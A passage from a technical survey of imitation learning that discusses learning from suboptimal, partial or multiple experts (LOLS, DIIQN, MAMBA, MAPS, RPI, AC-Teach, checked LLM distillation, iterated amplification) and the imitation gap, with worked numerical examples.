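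For $T$ decisions, such a path can contain on the order of $2^T$ updates, which is about a billion for 30 decisions. The result also applies to LOLS, but it depends on a loss designed to make the path long. The construction doesn't work when the loss is the number of wrong labels, for instance, because each label can then be corrected separately. The result mainly shows that a method with a poor starting policy can need a very large number of updates, even if it has much better information than any real learner has.

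#### The parsing results

Chang and colleagues tested LOLS on dependency parsing with three experts. The optimal expert always led to the best analysis still reachable. The suboptimal one took a good action when it was obvious and an arbitrary legal action otherwise, and had been the default choice in earlier work. The bad expert always took arbitrary legal actions. The scores are the percentage of words that the learner linked to the correct head, with the learner rolling in:

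| Expert | Expert finishes | Mixed, as in LOLS | Learner finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Suboptimal | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Bad | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

Mixing made almost no difference with the optimal expert, but it gained 3.1 points with the suboptimal expert and 13.6 with the bad one. When the learner rolls in and finishes every attempt, the expert has no influence, so the three scores in the last column should be equal. They differ by up to 0.7 points, so the 0.2-point loss from mixing with the optimal expert is probably noise.

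Mixing in a bad expert gave a result 1.9 points better than leaving it out, which is harder to explain. An expert that acts arbitrarily has no skill to pass on, so the gain may come from the greater variety of roll-outs. LOLS also outperformed SEARN, which scored 84.0, 81.1 and 63.4 with the three experts.

However, mixing can lower accuracy. In part-of-speech tagging with an optimal expert, accuracy was 95.6% when the expert completed the roll-outs and 94.1% with mixed roll-outs. If the expert is known to be optimal, there is little reason to let the learner complete them.

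LOLS also requires a task in which the trainer can return to a state, try every action and measure the final loss. Chang and colleagues describe a variant for systems already in use, such as a company's rules for laying out a web page. Each visitor reacts to only one layout, so the trainer can't compare every action, and copying the rules would be pointless because the company already has them. The variant tries a random action at one random decision in a small share of visits. Apart from a fixed error that depends on the learner, halving the guaranteed limit on excess loss takes roughly eight times as many visits.

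### Combining imitation with a reward

If the task provides a reward or cost that the learner can observe, the learner can practise on that as well as copy the expert. Daumé, in the lecture slides *imitation learning*, gives the general solution as a joint objective. Written with costs, the learner minimises

$$J(\pi) + z\,L(\pi)$$

where $L$ measures its disagreement with the expert and $z$ is the weight on imitation. Daumé calls the choice of $z$ the "big question". If it is too small, the expert gives little help when the learner needs it most. But any fixed weight above zero penalises the learner for departing from the expert, even where the expert is wrong.

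One option is to imitate first and then set $z$ to zero, which removes the imitation term. After imitating, the learner can learn from even a sparse reward, such as one point for each finished lap. The trainer needs a reward that reflects the real goal and a setting where the learner can safely make mistakes. But removing the imitation term abruptly can make the learner lose useful behaviour while its estimates of future reward are still poor.

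The weight can instead decrease as the learner improves. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) reduce it separately for each training example. Their method, DIIQN, builds on the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates the future reward of each action. DIIQN has recordings of the states an expert passed through, but not the expert's actions, so it infers them from similar changes of state in the learner's own experience.

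For each step the learner takes, DIIQN looks for an expert who started from a similar state. It then combines a loss based on the expert's step with one based on the learner's:

$$L = \Phi\,L_{\text{expert}} + (1-\Phi)\,L_{\text{own}}$$

The weight $\Phi$ is higher when the expert's action seems better than the learner's, according to the learner's current estimates. It is lower when those estimates are unreliable or the inferred action is doubtful. If no expert state is close enough, the learner uses only its own experience.

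The tests of DIIQN used five simplified Atari games, with 5 million training steps and 10 runs per game. The experts were DQN agents whose training was deliberately stopped early, at a mediocre score. In four games, DIIQN scored 24–130% higher than ordinary DQN after the same amount of training. In the fifth, Freeway, the two did about equally well because DQN could easily find a good policy without help.

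The experiments in three of the games also included methods that only imitate. Two of these came close to the experts' level but did not exceed it, the same plateau as in the invented kart run. DIIQN exceeded that level by a large margin, which shows that the experts' score was not the limit of the task. The comparison isn't quite fair to the imitators, because only DIIQN had access to the game's reward. DQN would also have beaten these experts with longer training, so the imitation mainly made learning faster.

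*Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ILDE, a method that aims to exceed the expert without seeing the true reward. It builds on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a second network is trained to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's, and the learner earns a reward when the network mistakes its behaviour for the expert's. ILDE adds a bonus for states and actions that the learner has rarely tried. It adds another for events that a model trained on the expert's recordings fails to predict, which encourages the learner to go where the expert did not.

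The paper reports scores above the expert's on Atari games and simulated robots. This is plausible because in many games, a player who survives longer also sees more new things. But the curiosity bonuses contain no information about the goal, and the paper acknowledges that they can lead a learner to pursue something the demonstrations never implied. For example, a kart learner rewarded for novelty might find the racing line, but it might also explore the grass. The theoretical guarantee covers the combined objective of imitation and curiosity, so it doesn't show that the learner will exceed the expert on the real task.

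### Weighting demonstrators by their skill

With several demonstrators of unknown quality, a trainer can try to work out whom to trust. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, do this using only the recordings and a label for who made each one. Their method, ILEED, assumes that demonstrator $i$ follows the optimal policy with probability $\rho_i$ and otherwise picks one of the $|A|$ actions at random:

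$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i}{|A|}$$

ILEED estimates the policy and the skill levels that together make the recordings most likely. Suppose two drivers each choose among four actions. In a certain state, one steers left 85% of the time and takes each other action 5% of the time, while the other steers left 40% of the time and takes each other action 20% of the time. Their behaviour fits an optimal policy that always steers left, with skill levels of 0.8 and 0.2. Behaviour cloning on equal amounts of data from the two would steer left only 62.5% of the time. In the full method, a demonstrator's skill can vary from state to state.

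In a simulated grid with obstacles, ILEED earned an average reward of 0.91 when only one of ten demonstrators was competent, compared with 0.18 for cloning. But cloning reached only 0.63 when all ten were competent, so the difference isn't entirely due to finding the good demonstrator. On a robot task with recordings from six people, ILEED's success rate averaged 66.4% across different selections of the data, compared with 61.6% for the strongest cloning method. With all six people's data, both scored 78%.

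The assumption of random errors is a serious limitation, because people tend to make systematic mistakes. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested ILEED on six demonstrators whose bad actions came from a half-trained policy. The share of data that came from an optimal policy ranged from 10% to 90% across the demonstrators. The table gives the average reward on four simulated locomotion tasks. The last column is for GAIL trained only on the optimal data, which a trainer could not normally identify.

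| Task | Cloning | ILEED | Pan and colleagues' method | GAIL, optimal data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,342 | 1,428 | 6,085 | 5,660 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,318 | 1,526 | 8,751 | 9,278 |
| Swimmer | 21 | 17 | 305 | 294 |
| Walker2d | 308 | 440 | 3,959 | 3,703 |

ILEED did no better than cloning on two of the four tasks. Pan and colleagues' own method, LEOS-IL, first trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each action. If an action is much more typical of some demonstrators than of others, that is evidence about its quality. LEOS-IL then alternates between scoring actions and estimating each demonstrator's skill from the scores.

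This can separate good behaviour from bad but doesn't show which is which, so an expert has to judge a few actions. The main experiments used five of these queries, and a single query worked about as well. The learner then practises in the environment with the scores as its reward, while the method keeps revising them.

LEOS-IL needs demonstrators of different skill, access to the environment and a little reliable advice. When only 5–15% of each demonstrator's data was optimal, it still did well, but it fell behind GAIL trained on the optimal data in three of the four tasks. At first, only 43–79% of the actions it classified as optimal were optimal, but practice and rescoring raised this to 88% or more.

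The design of the experiments somewhat favoured both methods. Beliaev and colleagues' simulated demonstrators made random errors, as ILEED assumes. In Pan and colleagues' data, all six demonstrators mixed the same good policy with the same bad one, as LEOS-IL assumes. Real demonstrators are likely to have individual bad habits as well as shared ones. Since some of the data came from an optimal policy, the experiment tests whether a method can find good behaviour in a mixture, not whether it can produce behaviour that nobody demonstrated.

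### Can a copy be better than its source?

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis write that an imitator cannot improve on the expert without a true reward or some other correcting signal. In their survey, they say people are often confused about how a learner trained only to mimic an expert could outperform it. This is possible, but only for certain kinds of error.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models on records of human chess games from the website Lichess. The models learned only to predict the next characters of a game record, without being given the rules. They trained three models, each only on games by players rated up to a limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The 1000 and 1300 models reached ratings of around 1500, well above every player in their data.

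They did so only at a low temperature, a setting that controls how a model chooses from its predictions. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move with the probability it predicts. Near 0, it almost always plays the move it considers most likely. Zhang and colleagues prove that if all the experts face the same situations equally often, an exact copy of their combined behaviour can't beat the best of them, because its expected score is their average. Choosing the most likely move instead works like a majority vote among the experts.

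Suppose that in a certain position, each player in a large group plays the best move 40% of the time and each of six worse moves 10% of the time. A model that copies these proportions also plays the best move 40% of the time, but when sampled at a temperature near 0, it almost always plays the best move. This also works with a single expert if its errors are random, as with the expert that took the better of two actions 90% of the time.

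The chess results are what we would expect if weaker players mostly play reasonable moves but occasionally blunder, with different players blundering in different positions. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the temperature of the 1000-rated model from 1 to 0.001, it chose the top move of Stockfish, a strong chess program, 30% of the time instead of 23%. Its estimated chance of winning from a typical position rose only from 37.8% to 40.0%, but it rose much more in a small number of positions.

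The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in the same way. They found less variety in the stronger group's moves, which supports this. But they could measure variety only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which excludes most of the middlegame.

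Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the effect using simulated experts whose errors they could control. They invented many facts about fictional people and places, and each expert knew some of them and had random false beliefs about the rest. A small language model trained on text from 100 experts, who each knew only 20% of the facts, answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The experts who knew a fact all gave the same answer, while the wrong answers were spread over many alternatives. At a temperature of 1, the model was only about as accurate as a single expert.

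Following the majority doesn't remove errors that most of the experts share. Suppose that 60% of chess players fall for the same trap and 40% find the right move. A model that copies them in proportion is right 40% of the time, but one that always plays the most likely move is never right. A low temperature therefore makes shared errors worse. Similarly, the majority of a hundred drivers can correct for one who brakes late at a particular bend, but if they all learned to keep to the middle of the road, the learner will too. Abreu and colleagues point out that non-experts often share misconceptions, but they found that a model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know.

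Zhang and colleagues describe what their chess models achieved as "just denoising of errors" and say it is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. A vote could produce the racing line only if that line were already the most common choice at each point on the track.

Asking an expert oracle the same question several times and taking the majority answer helps only if its errors vary. A solver that always applies the same shortcut will repeat the same mistake. Several experts with different methods are more useful, but the trainer still has to combine their answers. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) describes one interactive method, MEGA-DAgger, that filters out unsafe demonstrations and judges the experts by criteria specific to each scenario. These criteria add information that the experts' answers don't contain, so the trainer can reject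 a mistake even when most of the experts make it.

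## When the expert can do only part of the task

An expert can drive most of a track perfectly but never finish a lap. For example, a planning program whose map leaves out a tunnel fails at the tunnel even when it starts at the entrance, in the middle of the road and facing the right way. A learner that imitates this program won't get through either, even with more data or more accurate imitation.

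To find out which parts of the task the expert can do, the trainer can divide the task into stages and start the expert at the beginning of each one. The overall success rate is not enough, because a planner that fails only in the tunnel completes 0% of its laps, the same as one that leaves the road at the first bend. During training, the learner's failures concentrate at the stage where the expert fails, and more rounds of training don't remove them.

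### Why there is nothing to copy

The planner has no route inside the tunnel, so it returns whatever default its programmer chose, perhaps "straight on". DAgger stores this default like any other expert label, and a learner that copies it perfectly hits the wall in the same place as the planner.

AggreVaTe, which judges each action by letting the expert finish the attempt, does no better. Suppose an attempt costs 1 if the kart fails to finish the lap and 0 otherwise. Almost anywhere in the tunnel, the planner crashes whatever the learner did first, so

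$$Q^{\pi^*}(s,a) = 1 \quad \text{for every action } a$$

With a flat cost-to-go like this, the learner has no reason to prefer one action to another.

The cost is flat from the start of the lap. The planner handles the bends before the tunnel well, but whenever it takes over there, the attempt still fails in the tunnel, so good and bad cornering both get a cost of 1. DAgger would at least learn to drive as far as the tunnel entrance.

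The recoverability bound still holds, but it is useless when the expert never finishes the lap. A mistake in any of these states doesn't make the outcome worse, so $u = 0$, and the theorem guarantees only that the learner will do as well as the expert.

A more detailed cost, such as the distance left to drive, gives the learner an incentive to corner well on the way to the tunnel. Inside the tunnel, this cost helps much less because it measures only how far the kart gets before the planner crashes it. The learner has to get guidance for the tunnel from another expert, a reward, or someone who can break that stage into easier pieces.

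### Following the best expert in each state

With several experts, the learner could use each one where it is good. Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, study how to choose between them. They use rewards instead of costs, so let $V^k(s)$ be the expected remaining reward if expert $k$ does the rest of the task from state $s$. A natural rule is to follow the expert with the highest $V^k(s)$ in each state.

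In this invented example, the task has two halves, and the learner earns 1 for completing both and 0 otherwise:

| Expert | Chance of completing the first half | Chance of completing the second half | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

At the start, A's value is 0.2 and B's is 0.1, so the rule follows A, which always reaches the midpoint. At the midpoint, A's value is still 0.2 but B's is 1, so the rule switches to B and completes the task every time.

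Cheng and colleagues prove that this rule does at least as well as each expert, starting from any state. If it stayed with the expert it first chose, it would earn that expert's value, and it switches only to an expert with a higher value. They also describe a task where two experts each earn 0.5 alone, so testing them separately would not reveal that switching between them once earns 0.75 and switching twice earns the maximum of 1.

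Now suppose that A can't do the second half at all, so its chance there is 0 instead of 0.2. A's value at the start falls to 0. B's value is still 0.1, so the rule follows B through the first half and succeeds 10% of the time, although using A and then B would still succeed every time. The theorem holds, since 0.1 is as good as the better expert alone. But the rule doesn't use A in the first half, where A is perfect, because A's value also depends on how A would do in the second half, where B could take over.

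### How far look-ahead repairs this

Cheng and colleagues' method, MAMBA, aims at a different rule. It compares the states that each action leads to, and assumes that the best expert for the next state takes over there:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a) + \max_k V^k(s')\right]$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ is the next state. How much this helps with the changed example depends on the first half.

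If the first half is a single decision, look-ahead solves the problem. The right action leads to the midpoint, where B's value is 1, so the learner takes it and always succeeds.

Look-ahead can also work if the first half takes ten decisions. Suppose B gets each one right about 79% of the time, so it has a 10% chance of getting all ten right. After one correct action, only nine decisions remain and B's chance rises to about 13%. The correct action therefore looks better than B's own unreliable choice, and the same is true at each of the next nine decisions.

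But suppose the two experts take different routes. A drives through a tunnel in ten decisions. B can't drive the tunnel and takes a hill road, where it succeeds 10% of the time. One decision into the tunnel, neither expert would finish the task from there, so the best value is 0 and the learner takes the hill road instead. It may learn to drive the hill better than B does, but with one-step look-ahead, the tunnel looks worthwhile only at its last decision.

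MAMBA can look further ahead. It mixes look-aheads of every length and gives a look-ahead of $n$ decisions the weight $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{n-1}$, where the trainer sets $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Only look-aheads of at least ten decisions reach past the tunnel, and their combined weight is $\lambda^9$, which is 39% for $\lambda = 0.9$ but only 0.2% for $\lambda = 0.5$. At $\lambda = 1$, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. But the learner itself drives during the look-ahead, so it has to get through the tunnel by trial and error before a longer look-ahead can show that getting through was worthwhile.

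Removing A would change nothing in any of these three cases, because its value is 0 in every state and the highest value is therefore always B's. Where the learner found the right actions, it did so by trying them and measuring how they affected B's chances of success. MAMBA has the experts finish attempts and uses only the rewards they earn, not the actions they take, and A never earns a reward.

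Looking ahead isn't always better than following the best expert at each step, either. In another of Cheng and colleagues' examples, the best single expert would earn 0.7 after a left turn and 0.75 after a right turn. Look-ahead therefore goes right and earns 0.75. The simpler rule goes left, because the best expert at the start does, and then switches experts twice more to earn 1. With the rewards in different places, look-ahead earns more. Both rules value the next state as if one expert would act from then on, but that assumption fails because both choose again at every step.

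### Estimating who is good where

The learner doesn't know the experts' values and has to estimate them. In each round, MAMBA does the following:

1. It picks an expert and a moment in the attempt at random.
2. The learner acts until that moment, and then the expert finishes the attempt.
3. The rewards after the switch improve a model of that expert's value.
4. The learner makes a complete attempt alone, and an update favours the actions that did better than the highest estimated expert value.

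Cheng and colleagues tested MAMBA on four simulated control tasks, using partly trained networks as experts. The experts varied a lot in quality. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, for example, the best scored 87 and the worst 9. With only the best expert on that task, one-step look-ahead learned faster than reinforcement learning and clearly outperformed the expert, but it levelled off below the optimum. A $\lambda$ of 0.9 reached a higher score, while 0.5 did worst. On the other three tasks, adding weaker experts to the best one also helped. The benefit shrank on the more complex tasks, probably because the learner had to estimate the values of more experts from the same number of attempts.

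Picking experts at random wastes many of those attempts. *Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles* (Liu, Yoneda and colleagues, 2023) introduces MAPS, which chooses optimistically instead. It estimates each expert's value in the current state, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and has the expert with the highest total finish the attempt. MAPS may therefore choose an expert because its estimated value is high or because the estimate is uncertain, but it soon stops choosing one that keeps doing badly.

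For tasks with a finite number of states, they compare how often the learner must visit a state before it can identify the best expert there. Let $K$ be the number of experts, $\Delta_i$ the gap between the best expert's value and expert $i$'s, and $\delta$ the permitted chance of error. Up to constant factors, the limits are

$$\underbrace{K + \sum_i \frac{T^2}{\Delta_i^2}\log\frac{K}{\delta}}_{\text{MAPS}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{K\sum_i \frac{T^2}{\Delta_i^2}\log\frac{K}{\delta}}_{\text{random choice}}$$

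With ten experts, choosing at random takes roughly ten times as many visits. Experts of nearly equal value are the hardest to tell apart, but mistaking one for another does the least harm.

A variant, MAPS-SE, also chooses when to switch from the learner to an expert. The learner acts until it reaches a state where the value of the most promising expert is still uncertain, then hands control to that expert.

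MAPS outperformed MAMBA, reinforcement learning and the best expert on three of four simulated control tasks, each with three experts. The exception was a walking task, where Liu and colleagues suspect that MAPS's value estimates were poor for states early in training. In a running task with a good, a mediocre and a bad expert, MAPS soon sent most of its queries to the good one, while MAMBA kept dividing its queries about equally among the three. MAPS-SE did even better on that task, but its uncertainty threshold needed careful tuning.

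MAPS can make things worse for an expert like A, though. A's attempts always earn 0, so MAPS quickly learns to stop asking it.

### Learning alone where no expert helps

Liu, Yoneda and colleagues (2023) object in *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* that when all the experts are bad in the same state, MAMBA and MAPS still imitate the best of them. This is slightly unfair to MAMBA, which learns partly from its own rewards when $\lambda$ is above 0. Their method, RPI, adds the learner to the set of experts. If the learner's estimated value in a state is higher than every expert's, the learner tries to improve on itself, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

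RPI lets the learner finish an attempt only if a pessimistic estimate of the learner's value is higher than an optimistic estimate of every expert's. Suppose the best expert's value is 50, give or take 10, and the learner's is 60, give or take 15. The expert finishes, because its optimistic estimate is 60 and the learner's pessimistic estimate is 45. If the learner's value were 70, give or take 5, its pessimistic estimate would be 65 and the learner would finish. When updating the learner, RPI also ignores an expert's value if the estimate is too uncertain, and uses the learner's own value instead.

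This helps in the tunnel once the learner has got through a few times. Its own value there is then above 0, so it is no longer compared only with experts that always fail. It still has to get through the first time without help.

RPI had the best results on all eight tasks in its main comparison. The other methods included MAMBA, MAPS, reinforcement learning and a method that imitates first and then switches to reinforcement learning. On a cart-and-pole task, RPI scored 645 with three experts and less than 600 with any one of them. Comparing optimistic and pessimistic estimates instead of plain averages improved results by 40% overall. On the two tasks that gave a reward only at the goal, the imitation methods learned quickly but soon levelled off, while RPI kept improving.

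The experts in these studies came mostly from reinforcement learning runs at different stages of training. They varied in how well they did the whole task, rather than each mastering one stage of it and failing at the others. The results are good evidence that a learner can combine mediocre experts, but weaker evidence about learning from an expert that never finishes the task.

### Using the actions of an expert that never finishes

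Kurenkov, Mandlekar and colleagues (2019) designed *AC-Teach* for experts that can do only part of the task. They observe that DAgger and similar methods "assume that the expert is optimal and can solve the entire task", and their own method assumes neither. They call an expert partial if it gives useful advice in only some states, a set of experts insufficient if no way of switching between them would ever complete the task, and two experts contradictory if following one in some state sets back the other.

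At every decision, the learner and every expert each propose an action. A network called the critic estimates how much reward will follow each proposal, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The estimates are based on the assumption that later actions will be chosen the same way, not all by the expert or learner that made the proposal.

This makes A useful again. Once the critic has learned that B can finish from the midpoint, it gives a high value to an action that reaches the midpoint, then to the action before that, and so on back to the start. A's proposals can therefore score well even though A never completes the task. Unlike MAMBA, this approach requires the learner to see A's actions.

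The critic is untrained at first, so AC-Teach has to explore. It uses Thompson sampling, which means keeping many slightly different versions of the critic and drawing one at random for each decision. If the versions rate an expert differently, AC-Teach will sometimes choose that expert. As their ratings converge, its choices become consistent.

Exploring one decision at a time can still fail. If the method picked at random among A, B and the learner at each of the tunnel's ten decisions, A would drive the whole tunnel about once in 59,000 attempts. AC-Teach therefore tends to stay with its last choice. It switches only if the chance that the new action is better exceeds a threshold, which starts at 60% and falls by 1% of its value with each further decision, reaching 36% after 50 decisions.

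In one experiment, a point had to visit the four corners of a square in a random order, with a reward of 1 for each corner. Kurenkov and colleagues provided a separate expert for each corner and then took experts away. The learner still learned the whole task with three, two or only one of them. The task made this easier because moving to one corner is very similar to moving to another, and the learner earned a reward at each one.

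In another version of this task, which closely resembles the two halves, one expert always moved to the midpoint between the last corner and the next, and the other moved away from the midpoint towards the nearer corner. Starting from the last corner, the first expert alone would stop halfway, and the second alone would stay where it was. To reach the next corner, the learner had to use the first expert and then the second, and it learned when to use each. Both experts have a value of about 0 at the start of each side, so a rule that follows the expert with the highest value would have no basis for choosing between them.

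In a harder test of missing advice, a robot had to pick up a cube and place it at a target, but the only expert could do no more than pick it up. AC-Teach came close to the performance of a slightly unreliable expert that could do the whole task, while none of the other methods compared learned the task. However, the learner had a detailed reward based on the cube's distance from the target, so better attempts at placing received more reward.

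On the robot task, adding experts that acted at random slowed learning, though AC-Teach still outperformed the alternatives. On the square, random experts made little difference, and the learner soon stopped following an expert that always moved away from the goal. The tendency to stay with one expert helped on the two robot tasks but not on the square.

### Experts for different levels

Another solution is to make reaching the midpoint a separate goal. A achieves this goal every time, so ordinary imitation works again. DAgger can learn the first half from A and the second half from B.

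Hierarchical imitation learning splits a task between two policies. A high-level policy chooses the next subgoal, such as going through a particular door, and a low-level policy chooses the actions that achieve it. *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Le, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) lets the learner consult an expert on either level. An expert that knows the right order of rooms but can't control the character can still teach the high-level policy, while the low-level policy learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each completed subgoal. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player must do many things correctly before earning any points, this combination learned much faster than a method that used reinforcement learning for both policies.

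The division also reduces the expert's work. If the learner completes a subgoal by itself, the expert only has to confirm that it was the right subgoal and doesn't need to label every action.

Someone has to supply the subgoals and a test of whether the learner has achieved them, and the stages have to fit together. In a third task from Kurenkov and colleagues, a robot sweeps a cube to a target with a hook. One expert picks up the hook, another positions it, and two more sweep in different directions. The positioning expert moves the arm the same way whether or not the robot is holding the hook. If the first expert leaves the hook on the table, the positioning expert can make every movement correctly without positioning the hook. A test of each stage should therefore start from states where the previous expert actually finishes.

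### Checking whether a language model can solve the problem

A language model used as an expert is also competent at only part of its task, but the parts are separate problems instead of stages. It may reliably solve one mathematics problem and always fail the next. On-policy distillation normally trains the student to copy the expert's word choices on both.

The expert's confidence is a poor guide to which problems it can solve. *Verify Before You Distill* (2026) reports a test with ten of the expert's answers to each of 2,400 problems per subject. On problems that the expert solved less than half the time, its most confident answer was wrong 84% of the time in code and 61% in mathematics. Given a problem that the expert solved reliably and one that it didn't, its confidence identified the reliably solved one 73% of the time in mathematics but only 51% in code, barely better than chance.

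That paper's method, TGOPD, checks the expert's answers instead. The expert makes three attempts at each problem, and an automatic checker marks them. If at least two are correct, the learner uses ordinary on-policy distillation. Otherwise, the learner ignores the expert and uses reinforcement learning on that problem.

Three attempts give only a rough measurement. If the expert solves a problem with probability $p$, it passes the check with probability

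$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

An expert that solves the problem 90% of the time passes the check 97% of the time, while one that solves it 20% of the time passes about 10% of the time. A stricter check would exclude more bad advice but also more good advice. In tests with five attempts, requiring a simple majority worked about best. Song and Zheng also conclude that a threshold can be too high or too low.

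The reinforcement learning part compares the learner's own attempts at the same problem. Each attempt scores 1 if correct and 0 if not, and the update depends on the difference between each score and the group's average. If two of eight attempts are correct, the correct ones get $+0.75$ and the others get $-0.25$. If all eight fail, every difference is 0 and the learner learns nothing from the problem. The cost-to-go is flat again, this time because neither the expert nor the learner can do the task. A learner that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about 66% of the time.

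TGOPD outperformed ordinary on-policy distillation in all six single-subject comparisons, which covered mathematics, code and instruction following with learners of 4 and 35 billion parameters. The checks added fairly little overhead, because they used the expert's processors when these would otherwise have been idle while the learner generated its answers. But TGOPD needs problems whose answers a program can grade. It also tests the expert only on answers the expert writes from scratch, so an expert that passes may still provide poor guidance on how to continue a learner's faulty answer.

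*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the expert less influence and doesn't check it. The learner always trains on its own rewards. Only in attempts that score above the group's average do words that the expert would also have favoured get more of the credit. For a learner with 4 billion parameters, this raised average accuracy on ten mathematics benchmarks from 46.3% to 59.0%, compared with 56.0% for on-policy distillation.

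The two methods behave quite differently when only one of the models can solve a problem:

| Who solves the problem | TGOPD | Wang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Expert reliably, learner sometimes | Copies the expert | Rewards, with credit shared out by the expert |
| Expert reliably, learner never | Copies the expert | No update |
| Expert never, learner sometimes | Rewards alone | Rewards, with credit shared out by the expert |
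| Neither | No update | No update |

In the second case, TGOPD uses the expert where the learner most needs it, while Wang and colleagues' learner can benefit only if what it learns on other problems carries over. In the third case, their method still uses the expert to determine which words get credit, even though the expert can't solve the problem.

With several specialist models, a trainer can also send each problem to the expert for its subject. An expert that is good at mathematics in general may still fail on a particular problem, so some systems also check each expert's answer. Song and Zheng describe one such system, MT-SDPO. When it accepted every expert without checking, the learner could end up worse than it started. But for one of the learners, checking improved neither the overall score nor the score in the weakest subject. Another method they describe, CataOPD, first gives the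 learner extra attempts and uses the expert only for problems that remain unsolved.

### When nobody can do the whole task

*Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification, a way to train a model when no expert can solve the problem and no program can check the answer. The expert only needs to know how to break a question into easier ones and combine their answers.

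Suppose a machine shuffles 64 cards the same way each time, and we want to know where card 5 will be after 64 shuffles. The expert can look up the effect of one shuffle in a table but can't work out the effect of 64. But it can ask where the card will be after 32 shuffles, and then where a card in that position will be after 32 more. It can split each of those questions into two about 16 shuffles, and so on until each question is about a single shuffle.

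Training runs through the following steps again and again:

1. The expert splits a question into easier ones, the learner answers those, and the expert combines the answers.
2. A second model learns to imitate the expert's splitting and combining, so that the expert doesn't have to take part every time.
3. The learner trains to give the combined answer directly.

At first the learner can answer only the easiest questions. Once it can handle one shuffle, it can supply correct answers for two, and once it has learned those, it can supply them for four. The learner copies the combination of the expert and itself, which improves even though the expert does not.

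Christiano and colleagues tested this on five small algorithmic problems, including repeated shuffling and finding the shortest path through a network. The learner solved all five without receiving the correct answers or a reward, though it learned somewhat more slowly than a model trained directly on those answers.

A short hand-written program served as the expert in every experiment, and the researchers chose problems that they already knew a good way to split. The results therefore show that the training process can work, but not that people could split a difficult question in law or biology. For some problems, working out how to split them may be as hard as solving them.

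Errors can also build up. Suppose the learner is right about single shuffles 99% of the time and copies every mistake in its training answers. It will be right about two shuffles 98% of the time, because both parts have to be correct. After six doublings, its accuracy on 64 shuffles will be $0.99^{64}$, or about 53%. A learner that finds the underlying rule and ignores scattered mistakes will do better. But if the expert splits the questions wrongly, the mistakes will be systematic, and training will teach the learner to repeat them.

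## When the learner cannot reproduce what the expert does

An expert can be optimal, able to do the whole task and good at recovering from mistakes, and still be the wrong one to copy. The learner may not see what the expert sees, or its network may be too simple to represent the expert's policy. Either way, the learner's agreement with the expert levels off well below 100%, and more answers from the expert don't help.

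A trainer can find out why the learner doesn't match the expert by changing one thing at a time. If a test learner given all the expert's information agrees with the expert much more often, the original learner was missing information, and if the same improvement comes from a larger network with the same observations, it was missing capacity.

### Copying the average of the expert's answers

The imitation gap is the difference between the expert's policy and the closest copy available to a learner that sees less. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved what that closest copy looks like. Suppose the learner sees only an observation $o$ of the state $s$, and can represent every policy that depends on $o$ alone. If it learns by minimising the negative log of the probability it gives to the expert's choices, it ends up with

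$$\pi_{\text{copy}}(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu}\left[\pi^*(a \mid s) \mid o\right]$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of states in training. In other words, the learner takes each action as often as the expert does on average, across all the states that look the same to the learner.

At the blind bend with the stalled rival, this copy swerves left half the time and right half the time, whichever side the rival is on, so it hits the rival in half of its attempts. A learner that averages the steering angles hits it every time. DAgger changes $\mu$, but it doesn't solve the problem because the expert's answers at the bend still conflict.

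The copy can be much worse than the best policy for a learner with the same limited view. Weihs and colleagues describe a corridor with a goal at one end, where the learner starts in the middle and only the expert knows which end has the goal. Suppose each end is 10 steps away and the learner can see one step ahead. The expert needs 10 steps. A sensible learner would pick a direction, walk until it can see the end, and turn back if the goal isn't there, which takes 19 steps on average. The copy goes left or right at random at every step until it sees an end, and needs 91 steps on average. The expert always walks straight to the goal, so its answers never show that picking a direction and sticking to it is faster.

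In experiments with a two-dimensional version, Weihs and colleagues varied how far the expert could see. The cloned learner did nearly as well as possible when the expert saw exactly as far as the learner. When the expert saw even slightly farther, the learner did much worse, although the largest differences in how far they could see didn't always give the worst results.

### Four doors

In another example from the same paper, a learner faces four doors. The first has a reward of 1 behind it and opens with a code that never changes. A wrong code earns 0. The other three doors open without a code. One of them, chosen at random for each attempt, has a reward of 2 behind it, and the other two each give a reward of -2. Only the expert knows which door has the reward of 2.

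| Policy | What it does | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Opens the door with the reward of 2 | 2 |
| Copy of the expert | Opens one of the three unlocked doors at random | −2/3 |
| Best policy without the hidden fact | Enters the code at the first door | 1 |

The copy averages $(2-2-2)/3 = -2/3$, so it would do better by entering a wrong code every time. No imitator with equally little information could match the expert's choices more closely.

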